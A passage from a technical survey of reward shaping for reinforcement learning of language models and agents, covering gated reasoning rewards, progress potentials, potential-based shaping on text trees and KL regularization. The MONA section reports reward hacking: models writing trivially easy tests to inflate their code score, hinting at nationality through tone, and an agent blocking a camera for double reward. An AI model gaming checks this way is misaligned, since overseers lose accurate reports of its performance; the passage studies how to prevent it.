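A second theorem, meant to explain the gains in accuracy, also fails. It gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy, and one term of the bound is the variance of the TRM's advantages. Even if every response is correct, the TRM can score some higher than others. The bound then implies an improvement, although the success rate is already 1.

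### Whether the scorer measures better reasoning

One objection is that the model may only be learning to write what the scorer rates highly. Some of the evidence for better reasoning is circular. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models win most pairwise comparisons of reasoning quality, but the judge was again DeepSeek-V3.2, using the criteria behind the TRM's training labels.

The preference labels don't just reflect one judge's taste. Three human experts and three other language models judged 400 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, the humans agreed with the labels 90.0% of the time and the models between 86.3% and 93.0%. The TRM also helps with a task where correctness doesn't depend on the judge's taste. When it picked the best of 16 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 44.7% for a single attempt. The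 TRM scored only the reasoning, and its training data included no solutions labelled wrong.

The accuracy gains in training are the best reply, because nearly all the benchmarks measure accuracy with an answer check. The gains show that the score tracks something useful, but not that fewer correct answers now rest on bad reasoning like completion E's. The human judgements don't settle this either, because they concern solutions by ordinary models, and a model trained against the TRM may learn to write text that the TRM overrates. The gate limits the damage, since such text earns a reward only if its answer is correct.

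### Rewarding partial progress

The gate is no help with a problem that the model never solves, because every response then earns 0 and GRPO again learns nothing. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the group has $G$ responses, they all fail with probability

$$(1-p)^G.$$

For $G = 8$, this is 66% at $p = 0.05$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$.

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick et al., 2026) addresses this for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as building a clean database from six months of messy retail records. For each of the 1,170 tasks, a program first generates the correct data and then damages them in known ways. The agent receives the damaged files. The program has the correct version of the files for each stage, so it can grade the agent's workspace after every turn without a PRM or a language model as judge.

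The grade is a potential between 0 and 1:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\, \tilde c_v(s).$$

Each $v$ is a stage of the work, such as loading the sales records, and the weights $w_v$ add up to 1. The term $\tilde c_v(s)$ is the lowest score among stage $v$ and the stages it depends on. Correct totals computed from a wrong table therefore earn nothing. Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues check that 14 attempts to game the grader all score zero.

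The step reward is $\lambda$ times the change in potential, with $\lambda = 0.25$. The total for a run that ends in workspace $s_T$ is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + \lambda\,\Phi(s_T),$$

the same form as the total in ProCredit, with stages of work in place of acceptance tests. The final potential stays in on purpose. If it were zero, all failed runs would have the same total again. Crediting each turn with the rewards that follow it would not help, because in a failed run the credit would be $-\lambda\Phi(s_{t-1})$, which doesn't depend on what the agent did in turn $t$.

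For each of 12 versions of the database task, Hu and colleagues sampled eight runs from an untrained model and eight from a trained one. All 192 runs scored 0 on the final check, so the model could not have learned anything from any of the 24 groups. With the potential added, rewards varied within every group.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they give up policy invariance and keep only agreement on which runs are best. Every run that passes earns 1.25, and one that fails earns at most 0.25. As with ProCredit, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged on any task that the agent can solve. Their reward therefore changes the optimum less than the gated reward does, even though the gated reward comes with a theorem and they claim no invariance. The optimum does change on tasks the agent cannot solve, where all policies used to tie and the best policy is now the one that completes the most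 work.

In an ablation, Qwen3.5-9B was trained with different rewards and tested on 18 tasks from the computing and mathematics parts of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five runs per task.

| Training reward | Mean graded score | Runs that fully solved the task | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.25 | 6% | 1 of 18 |
| Final check only | 0.25 | 6% | 1 of 18 |
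| Final check plus the potential itself at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 1 of 18 |
| Final check plus changes in potential | 0.29 | 7% | 2 of 18 |

The progress reward raised the graded score, which gives partial credit much as the reward does. It barely changed how often the model finished a task, and the gap in the last column is a single task. It more clearly reduced training compute, to 9.0 GPU-hours per step from 16.7 with only the final check, where the trainer had to keep replacing groups with equal rewards. Using the potential itself as the reward at every turn made runs longer, much like the padding under summed PRM scores, and more runs ran out of room before submitting anything.

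Training raised the larger Qwen3.8-27B's success rate per run from 4% to 10% on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line work. The model solved 3of the tasks at least once before training and 5 after. These gains include the effect of the new training tasks as well as the reward, because the comparison is with the untrained model.

### Limited capacity

Both rewards are highest for correct answers on each prompt. This determines the best policy only if the model's behaviour on each prompt can be set independently. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving on one can make it worse at another. The best policy may then have a lower success rate on one prompt in exchange for a higher bonus on another.

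Suppose a model can reach only two policies, and we train on two prompts with the gated reward at $\alpha = 0.2$. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Prompt 1: accuracy | Prompt 1: reasoning score | Prompt 2: accuracy | Prompt 2: reasoning score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.657 |
| Second policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.666 |

The second policy reasons more neatly on prompt 1 and fails more often on prompt 2. Its average accuracy is 70%, compared with 75% for the first policy, but it receives more reward.

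As with a capped bonus, the possible loss has a limit. A policy with accuracy $p$ has an expected reward between $(1-\alpha)p$ and $p$, so one with accuracy $p'$ can replace it only if

$$p' \ge (1-\alpha)\,p.$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy could fall from 75% to 60%, and at $\alpha = 0.8$ to 15%. When Zhang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average on the mathematics benchmarks was 46.1% at 0.2, 45.7% at 0.5 and 43.8% at 0.8. The answer check alone gave 44.0%, so the gain disappeared at 0.8, although the best response to each prompt is correct at all three settings.

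Hu and colleagues derive a similar limit for their reward. If two policies pass with probabilities $p_1 < p_2$, the less successful one can earn more only if

$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda\,(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda},$$

which is at most 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.25$. For example, a policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise gets 90% of the way earns about 0.33. One that passes 20% of the time and otherwise gets 10% of the way earns 0.27. For a trainer who values nearly finished work this may be the right order, but it is not the order of the success rates.

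### When the outcome reward itself favours cheating

Gated and progress rewards both trust the final check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, consider what happens when the check is flawed and the overseer can't see how a model exploits it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method ignores the rewards that follow an action and chooses the action that maximizes

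$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. This is immediate credit with foresight built into the score. The model gains nothing now from setting up a reward later, unless the overseer can see why the set-up is a good idea.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another language model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote code, whose score was the fraction of those tests it passed. The test score counted one tenth as much as the code score. Suppose that careful tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the code passes 60% of the careful ones and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, careful tests lead to a total reward of 0.69 and trivial tests to 1.09, so training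 favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.09 either way, so trivial tests have no advantage.

In ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced models that wrote correct but far too easy tests. These models earned a high measured reward, but their code did badly on good held-out tests. Models trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-out tests, even though both methods used the same scores for training. The step reward did not prevent the problem in the ordinary runs, because the models could still accept less reward at one step to get more at the next. Potential-based shaping would not have prevented it either, because writing easy tests was optimal under the reward and shaping would have preserved that optimum.

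Whether MONA changes the optimum depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reward $r^A$ is the optimal value of the next state, MONA's policy is optimal under the ordinary reward. If that reward is flawed, the policy therefore exploits the flaw, as ordinary optimization would. To avoid this, they require that approval not depend on observed outcomes. This requirement rules out step labels computed from sampled continuations, such as those used to train the PRM of Gao and colleagues.

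Another experiment shows what can go wrong when approval for a step depends on the outcome. A model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When approval for the rewrite came from scoring the decision a frozen model made from it, the model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewrite.

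A model trained with MONA won't learn a good plan if the plan makes no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a Go move that looked like a blunder when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

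It is also unclear how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits another of the original experiments, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and collecting the reward twice. In the original results, an agent given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with learned classifiers. In the best run with this approval, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

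That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had mostly not learned the task. Its approval score also subtracted a predicted probability of cheating, which requires some knowledge of what cheating looks like. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer has no such knowledge.

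## Does the potential form guarantee anything when every state is a full prefix?

A reward for heading towards the goal made Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist ride in circles. No potential on positions produces that reward, so requiring the potential form would have ruled it out. The same requirement rules out nothing for text when the state is the full prefix, because every step reward is then a potential difference, including the summed PRM scores that led models to pad their solutions. The terminal condition protects the optimum instead.

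### Every step reward is a potential difference

Take any step reward that depends only on the text written so far. Give the prompt a potential of 0, and give every later prefix the sum of the step rewards collected on the way to it:

$$\Phi(x) = 0, \qquad \Phi(x, z_{\le k}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, z_{\le j}).$$

Subtracting one potential from the next leaves only the newest reward:

$$\Phi(x, z_{\le k}) - \Phi(x, z_{\le k-1}) = r(x, z_{\le k}).$$

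This construction works because the prefixes form a tree, so each prefix has exactly one sum.

A discount changes the formula but not the conclusion. Write $s_k$ for the prefix after step $k$ and $r_k$ for the reward of that step. We need $r_k = \gamma\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})$, and solving this for each prefix in turn gives

$$\Phi(s_k) = \gamma^{-k}\Big(\Phi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \gamma^{j-1} r_j\Big),$$

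where the potential of the prompt can be any number.

The table shows the undiscounted formula applied to the raw PRM scores of the running example. The end-of-text token is again a separate final move.

| Completion | Potential after step 1 | After step 2 | After the last step | Total bonus if the finished response keeps this potential | Total bonus if it has potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
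| A (correct, short) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B (wrong, short) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| C (correct, restated) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| D (wrong, filler) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |

The last two columns both use rewards in the potential form, with the same potential at every unfinished prefix. The padded wrong answer receives a total reward of 10.1 in one column and 0 in the other, where the reward at the end-of-text token cancels the reward from the filler.

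This is consistent with the earlier result that a step reward is independent of step boundaries only if it is a potential difference. That result concerns a potential that depends only on the text, not on how it is divided into steps. The potential here is a running total, which rises whenever the model adds another boundary and collects another score.

### The equal-total condition

For a fixed prompt $x$ and weight $\alpha > 0$, adding $\alpha B$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every outcome reward $R$ exactly when $B(x,y)$ is the same for all completions $y$.

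If every completion of prompt $x$ has the same total bonus $c(x)$, every policy's expected reward on that prompt rises by $\alpha c(x)$, so the same policies remain optimal.

For the other direction, suppose two completions have different totals, with $B(x,y_1) > B(x,y_2)$. Let the outcome reward $R$ be 1 for both and 0 for every other completion. A policy that always writes $y_2$ is optimal under $R$. For any $\alpha > 0$, it earns less under the combined reward than a policy that always writes $y_1$, so it is no longer optimal and the set of optimal policies has changed.

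The counterexample only breaks a tie between two correct answers, which a trainer may not mind. If one-way preservation is enough, the question is how far a bonus can go before it puts a wrong answer on top. Let $R$ give 1 to $y_2$ alone. Then $y_2$ remains the only best completion exactly when

$$\alpha\,\big[B(x,y_1) - B(x,y_2)\big] < 1$$

for every other completion $y_1$. So if we want one-way preservation for every 0-or-1 outcome reward that some completion can earn, no two totals may differ by $1/\alpha$ or more. This is the gap bound again, and it turns out to be necessary as well as sufficient. If the outcome reward can also take values in between, as with partial credit, even one-way preservation requires equal totals. Whenever the bonus favours $y_1$ by some amount, an outcome reward could favour $y_2$ by half that amount and be overruled.

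A bonus has the same total on every completion exactly when it is potential-based shaping that meets the terminal condition. If that total is $c$ (the discounted total when there is a discount), starting the construction from $\Phi(x) = -c$ instead of 0 gives every finished response potential 0. From any prefix, the bonus still to come is also the same for every continuation, because it is $c$ minus what the response has already collected.

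Different prompts can have different totals, but every policy's average reward still changes by the same amount, $\alpha$ times the average of $c(x)$ over the prompts. A network with limited capacity therefore cannot increase its average reward by giving up accuracy on one prompt for a bonus on another, as it could under a gated reward.

The terminal condition removes most of the designer's freedom in choosing rewards. A designer who rewards every token chooses $V$ numbers at each unfinished prefix, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The potential form alone leaves all of them free. Adding the terminal condition leaves only the prefix's potential free, which is one number in 100,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

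### Where paths meet or loop

On a grid, the potential form rules out some bonuses. One square of the grid has two routes from its top left corner to its bottom right. If a designer gives a bonus of 1 for moving right along the top edge and nothing for any other move, the route that goes right and then down totals 1, while the route that goes down and then right totals 0. A potential difference would give both routes the same total, so no potential produces this bonus.

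Jenner and colleagues call two such routes, each two moves long with the same start and end, a diamond. They call the difference between the two discounted totals the curl, after the quantity in vector calculus that helps detect whether a force field comes from a potential. Any potential-based bonus has zero curl on every diamond. Loops give a similar test. Klassen's bonus for forward moves fails it because the bonus doesn't add up to 0 over a round trip.

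Jenner and colleagues can conclude from zero curl that a bonus is safe only in a graph where any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that meet again. Text never meets this requirement, because once two responses differ in a single token, their prefixes never coincide again. There are therefore no two distinct routes between the same states to compare, and the curl is zero for every step reward, whether or not it is safe.

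The same arithmetic can form a grid, where paths can meet, or a tree, where they can't, depending on what counts as the state. In the running example, the alternative solution reaches 97 by way of 85. If the state were only the latest result, this solution and completion A would reach the same state at 97, and any potential-based bonus would have to be equal for both. The milestone reward gives A more, so it would not be potential-based. When the state is the full prefix, the two solutions reach different states, and the milestone reward has a potential, as every other reward does.

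### Agents that change files and call tools

A coding agent can return its files to an earlier state by undoing an edit. If the potential depends only on the files, as in ProCredit, breaking a function and then repairing it earns no net reward. A bonus for every repaired test, with no penalty for breaking one, cannot be written as a difference in such a potential. The potential form therefore excludes this bonus, which an agent could exploit by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code.

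But the agent doesn't choose its actions from the files alone. The language model also reads the record of its earlier commands and their output, so the state of its decision process is that whole history, and histories form a tree. On histories, the bonus for every repair is a potential difference after all, with the number of repairs so far as the potential. (Histories can meet again if the agent replaces its old record with a summary, since two different pasts may lead to the same summary.)

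This partial protection therefore comes from the designer's decision to compute the potential from the files. If there is no discount and the potential stays between 0 and 1, the bonus stays within the gap bound for any $\alpha$ below 1, however long the agent works. The full guarantee needs the terminal condition here too.

Tools can also return random results, which text generation never does. Skalse and colleagues show that moving reward between an action's possible results doesn't change any action's value, as long as the average stays the same. For example, suppose a search gets a reward of 1 if it returns within a second and −1 otherwise, and each happens half the time. Two runs can then have very different totals, but the value of each action is the same as before. The designer has to know the probabilities for this to work. If the search is fast 60% of the time, each search adds 0.2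 on average, and the agent has a reason to keep searching.

### The general theorems

The equal-total condition is a special case of results for general decision processes. Jenner and colleagues start from a graph of allowed transitions, which represents partial knowledge of how the world works. For instance, a designer may know that a robot can only move between neighboring cells of a grid, but not know where the walls are. They call a bonus conservative if any two infinite routes from the same state have the same discounted total. They prove that the conservative bonuses are exactly the potential differences with a bounded potential.

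Every conservative bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the original reward and whichever of the allowed transitions actually occur. The converse holds if the graph has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever two different states can follow a state, two different actions could lead to them, one for each. This condition is needed because a bonus can't influence a choice that doesn't exist. If an agent's only available action is to flip a coin, a bonus for heads violates conservativeness but doesn't change any decision.

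Ng and colleagues' 1999 proof of the converse assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, which isn't true of text. The weaker requirement of distinguishing actions is enough, though, and text meets it because each possible next prefix has its own token. The converse therefore covers text, even though two different routes never reach the same prefix.

Jenner and colleagues also show that a bonus preserves the set of optimal policies for every original reward exactly when it preserves the ranking of all policies for every original reward, and exactly when every policy is optimal under the bonus alone. A designer who preserves the optimal policies for every outcome reward therefore also preserves the whole ranking, which Skalse and colleagues suggested might be prudent.

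Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for a single known environment. Adding a bonus lowers the return of every possible run by the same constant $k$ exactly when the bonus is potential-based with potential $k$ at every starting state, apart from changes to transitions that can never occur. Their definition of a potential includes the terminal condition. In the proof, they assign to each state the amount

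$$\frac{k + \text{discounted bonus collected so far}}{\gamma^n},$$

where $n$ is the number of moves made. This is the discounted tree formula with $\Phi(x) = k$. In a general graph, several routes can lead to the same state, and the proof has to show that they all give the same number. In text there is only one route, so this part is automatic. The lemma uses a single $k$ for all starting states, which is more than a trainer needs, since each prompt can have its own constant.

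Both papers assume an infinite horizon and a discount below 1, whereas a response ends and its trainer usually doesn't discount. To fit a finished response into their framework, one lets it lead back to itself forever, like the absorbing state in Han and Hu's set-up. If this loop pays no bonus, the potential there must satisfy

$$\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0.$$

With $\gamma < 1$, the only solution is $\Phi(s) = 0$, so the terminal condition holds automatically. With $\gamma = 1$, any number solves the equation, so finished responses can have different potentials. Anyone who takes the theorem from the discounted case and sets $\gamma = 1$ must therefore assume the terminal condition separately. The direct proof of the equal-total condition avoids this problem because the length limit keeps all the sums finite without a discount.

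The loop also explains where the leftover that Grześ warned about comes from. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a finished response has potential 1.8. If the shaping formula also applies to the loop, each move there adds a reward of −0.018. Over infinitely many moves, these rewards have a discounted sum of −1.8, which cancels the leftover. Language model training stops at the end of the text, so the leftover remains.

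Jenner and colleagues give an example that resembles a small text tree. The states are integers. From 0 one can step to 1 or −1, and after that only further out in the same direction. At most one route connects any two numbers, so every bonus is the difference of some potential. But suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and each step to the right pays 1, while steps to the left pay nothing. Going right is then worth 10 and going left 0, so the bonus can change which direction is best. Any potential that produces this bonus grows without limit on at least one side. Requiring a bounded potential therefore excludes the bonus, and serves the same purpose for endless routes as the terminal condition does for finished responses. For text with a maximum length, this requirement excludes nothing, because a finite tree has finitely many states and every potential on it is bounded.

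### Potentials that depend on the rest of the response

The construction at the start of this section fixes the potential of the prompt and lets the ends vary. One can also work backwards from the end of a single finished response, setting the potential there to 0 and choosing each earlier potential so that the difference matches the step reward. The terminal condition then holds, and every reward is a difference of potentials. Kim and Yun (2026) describe their rewards for the steps of formal proofs this way in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, but they disclaim any guarantee of optimality.

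In the running example with raw PRM scores, the backward method gives the following numbers.

| Completion | Potential of the prompt | Potential after $17 \times 6 = 102$ | Potential at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| B (wrong, short) | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C (correct, restated) | −4.5 | −3.6 | 0 |
| D (wrong, filler) | −10.1 | −9.2 | 0 |

The prompt is a single state, so it should have one potential, but here it has four. Telescoping still works for each completion and leaves $-\Phi(x)$, which is 10.1 for D and 1.8 for A. In the usual proof this term is harmless because the model doesn't choose the prompt. Here the term depends on what the model writes after the prompt. It is the original bonus, so it can influence the choice between completions just as much as before. The total has to appear at one end of the response or the other, and the backward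 method only moves it from the end to the beginning.

The proof for the Thinking Reward Model has a related fault, since its potential for a prefix depended on whether the final answer would be correct. However, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change while the agent is learning, as long as each shaping reward subtracts the value the potential had when the agent arrived in the state. Later changes then don't affect the amount already subtracted, and the starting potential can't depend on future actions.

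### Reward equivalence without a terminal condition

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It was derived for whole responses, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what it means for single tokens. They define two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ as equivalent if some potential satisfies

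$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

and then cite the 1999 theorem for the conclusion that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy.

The definition has no terminal condition. For text, this makes any two reward functions equivalent, because the difference between them is a token reward and therefore has a potential. For example, a reward of 1 for answering 97 would be equivalent to a reward of 1 for answering 107.

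It would also break the link between rewards and preferences. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their total rewards. Under the outcome reward alone, people would prefer A to D with probability 0.73. Adding the summed PRM scores at $\alpha = 0.2$, which the definition allows, changes the totals for A and D to 1.36 and 2.02, which lowers that probability to 0.34.

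The paper's results survive, because Rafailov and colleagues apply the definition only to one particular potential. This is $V^*$, the optimal value function of an objective that includes a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They set $V^*$ to zero at the end of every response, both in the derivation that precedes the definition and in the theorem that follows it. The token rewards they obtain then add up to

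$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, and the preferences don't change. The definition only needs to add "with $\Phi$ equal at all finished responses".

Rafailov and colleagues come close to identifying the reason in an appendix, where they note that the token process is tree-structured and that a model can never return to an earlier state. They use this to prove that each reward function has its own optimal action-value function, but they don't consider how it affects their definition of equivalence.

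Rafailov and colleagues' own interpretation of the potential also implies the missing terminal condition. A language model turns a list of scores, one per token, into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. They identify the potential with this free number. There is one such number for each unfinished prefix and none after the end-of-text token, where the model has no next token to score. The terminal condition likewise leaves the potential free only at unfinished prefixes.

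### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Advice often comes as a reward for actions, such as "move right or down", and it can be hard to express as a potential on states. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice automatically. They let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, an extension by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, and let it change during learning. If $R^\dagger$ is the advice, the learner estimates a second value function $\Phi$ for the reward $-R^\dagger$, alongside its estimates for the main task. Once $\Phi$ has converged, the Bellman equation gives

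$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big],$$

so the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the advice on average. On the grid where the plain bonus had failed, the converted advice sped up learning.

They also claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if $\Phi$ starts at zero. This can't be true for all advice. If the shaping reward equals the advice $R^\dagger$ on average, the learner maximizes $R + R^\dagger$, and bad advice can make a bad policy optimal for that sum.

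*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows where Harutyunyan and colleagues made the error. They had summed the shaping rewards from the beginning of learning, which leaves the initial potential as $-\Phi_0(s,a)$, but this is correct only for the first action the learner ever takes. For an action at time $t$, the sum leaves $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which uses the potential at that moment and is no longer zero. This leftover term can change which action is best because it differs between actions, whereas an ordinary potential would leave the same term for every action in a state.

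In the running example, if the advice gives a reward of 2 for the faulty subtraction after the prefix $17 \times 6 = 102$, the learned $\Phi$ is −2 for that subtraction and 0 for the correct one. The response ends after this step, so the shaping reward for the faulty step is $0 - (-2) = 2$. The faulty step now has a higher value than the correct step, whose value is still 1. Adding $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back before comparing actions corrects this by returning the two values to 0 and 1.

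To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that gave a reward of 1 for each move away from it. The original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with much more exploration, but the corrected one did. When they reversed the advice so that it pointed towards the goal, however, the corrected learner learned more slowly than one with no advice. Helpful advice makes $\Phi$ more and more negative for the good actions, so adding its latest value back biases the learner against the actions that the advice recommends.

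Delta has the same structure, although Gao and colleagues don't present it that way. In text, a prefix plus the next step is just a longer prefix. Let the potential of choosing step $k$ be $-\alpha r_k$, and 0 for the last step. The shaping reward for the earlier steps is then $\alpha(r_k - r_{k+1})$, which is Delta. The leftover $\alpha r_k$ is the PRM term in the step's credit, so here the correction would restore the optimum by removing the PRM's influence on the choice of step.

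Behboudian and colleagues suggest leaving the reward alone and using the advice only to choose actions. Their learner estimates the value of each action from the original reward, estimates $\Phi$ separately, and picks the action that maximizes

$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a),$$

where the weight $\xi_t$ starts at 1 and falls to 0. After that the advice has no effect, and the learner can converge to the optimal policy of the original task. With good advice it learned faster than the unaided learner on the larger grid from the 2015 paper and at balancing a pole on a cart. With bad advice on the small grid, it still found the optimal route. The speed of the decay matters, though, and they chose it to suit the advice. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice and about 50 for good advice, and a trainer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make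 that choice in advance.

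## Does the guarantee hold under KL and entropy regularization?

The equal-total condition concerns expected reward alone, but many trainers also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single prompt, the KL-regularized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

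The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the policy matches the reference, and the weight $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly deviations are penalized. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) write in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the penalty keeps responses plausible and discourages degenerate text that exploits the reward model. They also note that without discounting, penalizing each token's divergence is equivalent to penalizing the divergence of the whole completion.

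*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states this objective and cites Ng and colleagues (1999) for the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their theorem doesn't include a penalty, so the guarantee needs a new proof. The proof is short if the potential meets the terminal condition. Shaping then changes the total reward of every completion by the same constant, and the penalty doesn't depend on the reward. The objective therefore changes by the same amount for every policy, including those that a network with limited capacity can reach.

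### Soft values shift by the potential

A second proof shows what happens at each prefix. It uses the soft Bellman equations, which take the penalty into account. For text without discounting, they are

$$Q_\beta(s,a) = u(s,a) + V_\beta(s'), \qquad V_\beta(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta},$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q_\beta(s,a) - V_\beta(s))/\beta},$$

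with $V_\beta = 0$ at finished responses. The soft value $V_\beta$ is the best achievable future reward minus future penalties. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a softer version. As Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Policy Optimization*, this version approaches the true maximum when $\beta$ is small and the reference model's average when $\beta$ is large. (Rafailov and colleagues include $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in their $Q$, which changes the formulas but not the policy.)

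With a 0-or-1 outcome reward, the soft value depends only on the reference model's chance of success $p$ from that prefix:

$$V_\beta(s) = \beta\log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

In the running example, let the reference be the policy before training and let $\beta = 0.1$. The soft value is 0.931 at the prompt, where $p = 0.5$, and 0.978 after the shared first step, where $p = 0.8$. It is 1 after the correct subtraction and 0 after the faulty one.

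Now add the shaping reward $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi = 0$ at finished responses, and work backwards from the end. Suppose that the shaped soft value of the next prefix is $V_\beta(s') - \Phi(s')$, which is true at finished responses because both terms are zero. Then

$$Q'_\beta(s,a) = u(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + V_\beta(s') - \Phi(s') = Q_\beta(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action value at $s$ falls by the same number, and this number can move outside the logarithm:

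$$V'_\beta(s) = \beta\log\Big(e^{-\Phi(s)/\beta}\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta}\Big) = V_\beta(s) - \Phi(s).$$

The soft $Q$ and soft $V$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$. The optimal policy depends only on their difference, so it stays the same.

*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) gives a similar proof by induction. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the result also holds for policies that aren't optimal, as it does without a penalty.

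Like the 1999 proof, this one assumes that adding the same constant to every action value in a state does not change how likely each action is to be chosen. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this condition explicitly. Choosing actions in proportion to their values would violate it. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.4 would give odds of 2 to 1, but subtracting 0.2 from both would change the odds to 3 to 1.

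Entropy regularization adds a bonus $\beta H(\pi)$ for spreading probability over many completions. It is KL regularization with a uniform reference. If a prompt has $N$ possible completions and the reference gives each the same probability, the KL divergence is $\log N - H(\pi)$, and $\log N$ is the same for every policy. Both proofs therefore still apply, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the entropy version as a generalization of the 1999 theorem. (This reference is uniform over completions, which isn't the same as uniform over tokens. Almost all possible completions are as long as the limit allows, so it strongly favours continuing over stopping.)

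### A stricter test

The regularized objective also has a closed-form solution. Collect everything inside one logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R+\alpha B)/\beta}}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{R(x,y)+\alpha B(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

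and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so there is exactly one optimal policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as an exponential tilt of the original model by the reward.

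We can now compare the optimal policy with and without the bonus. Their ratio is

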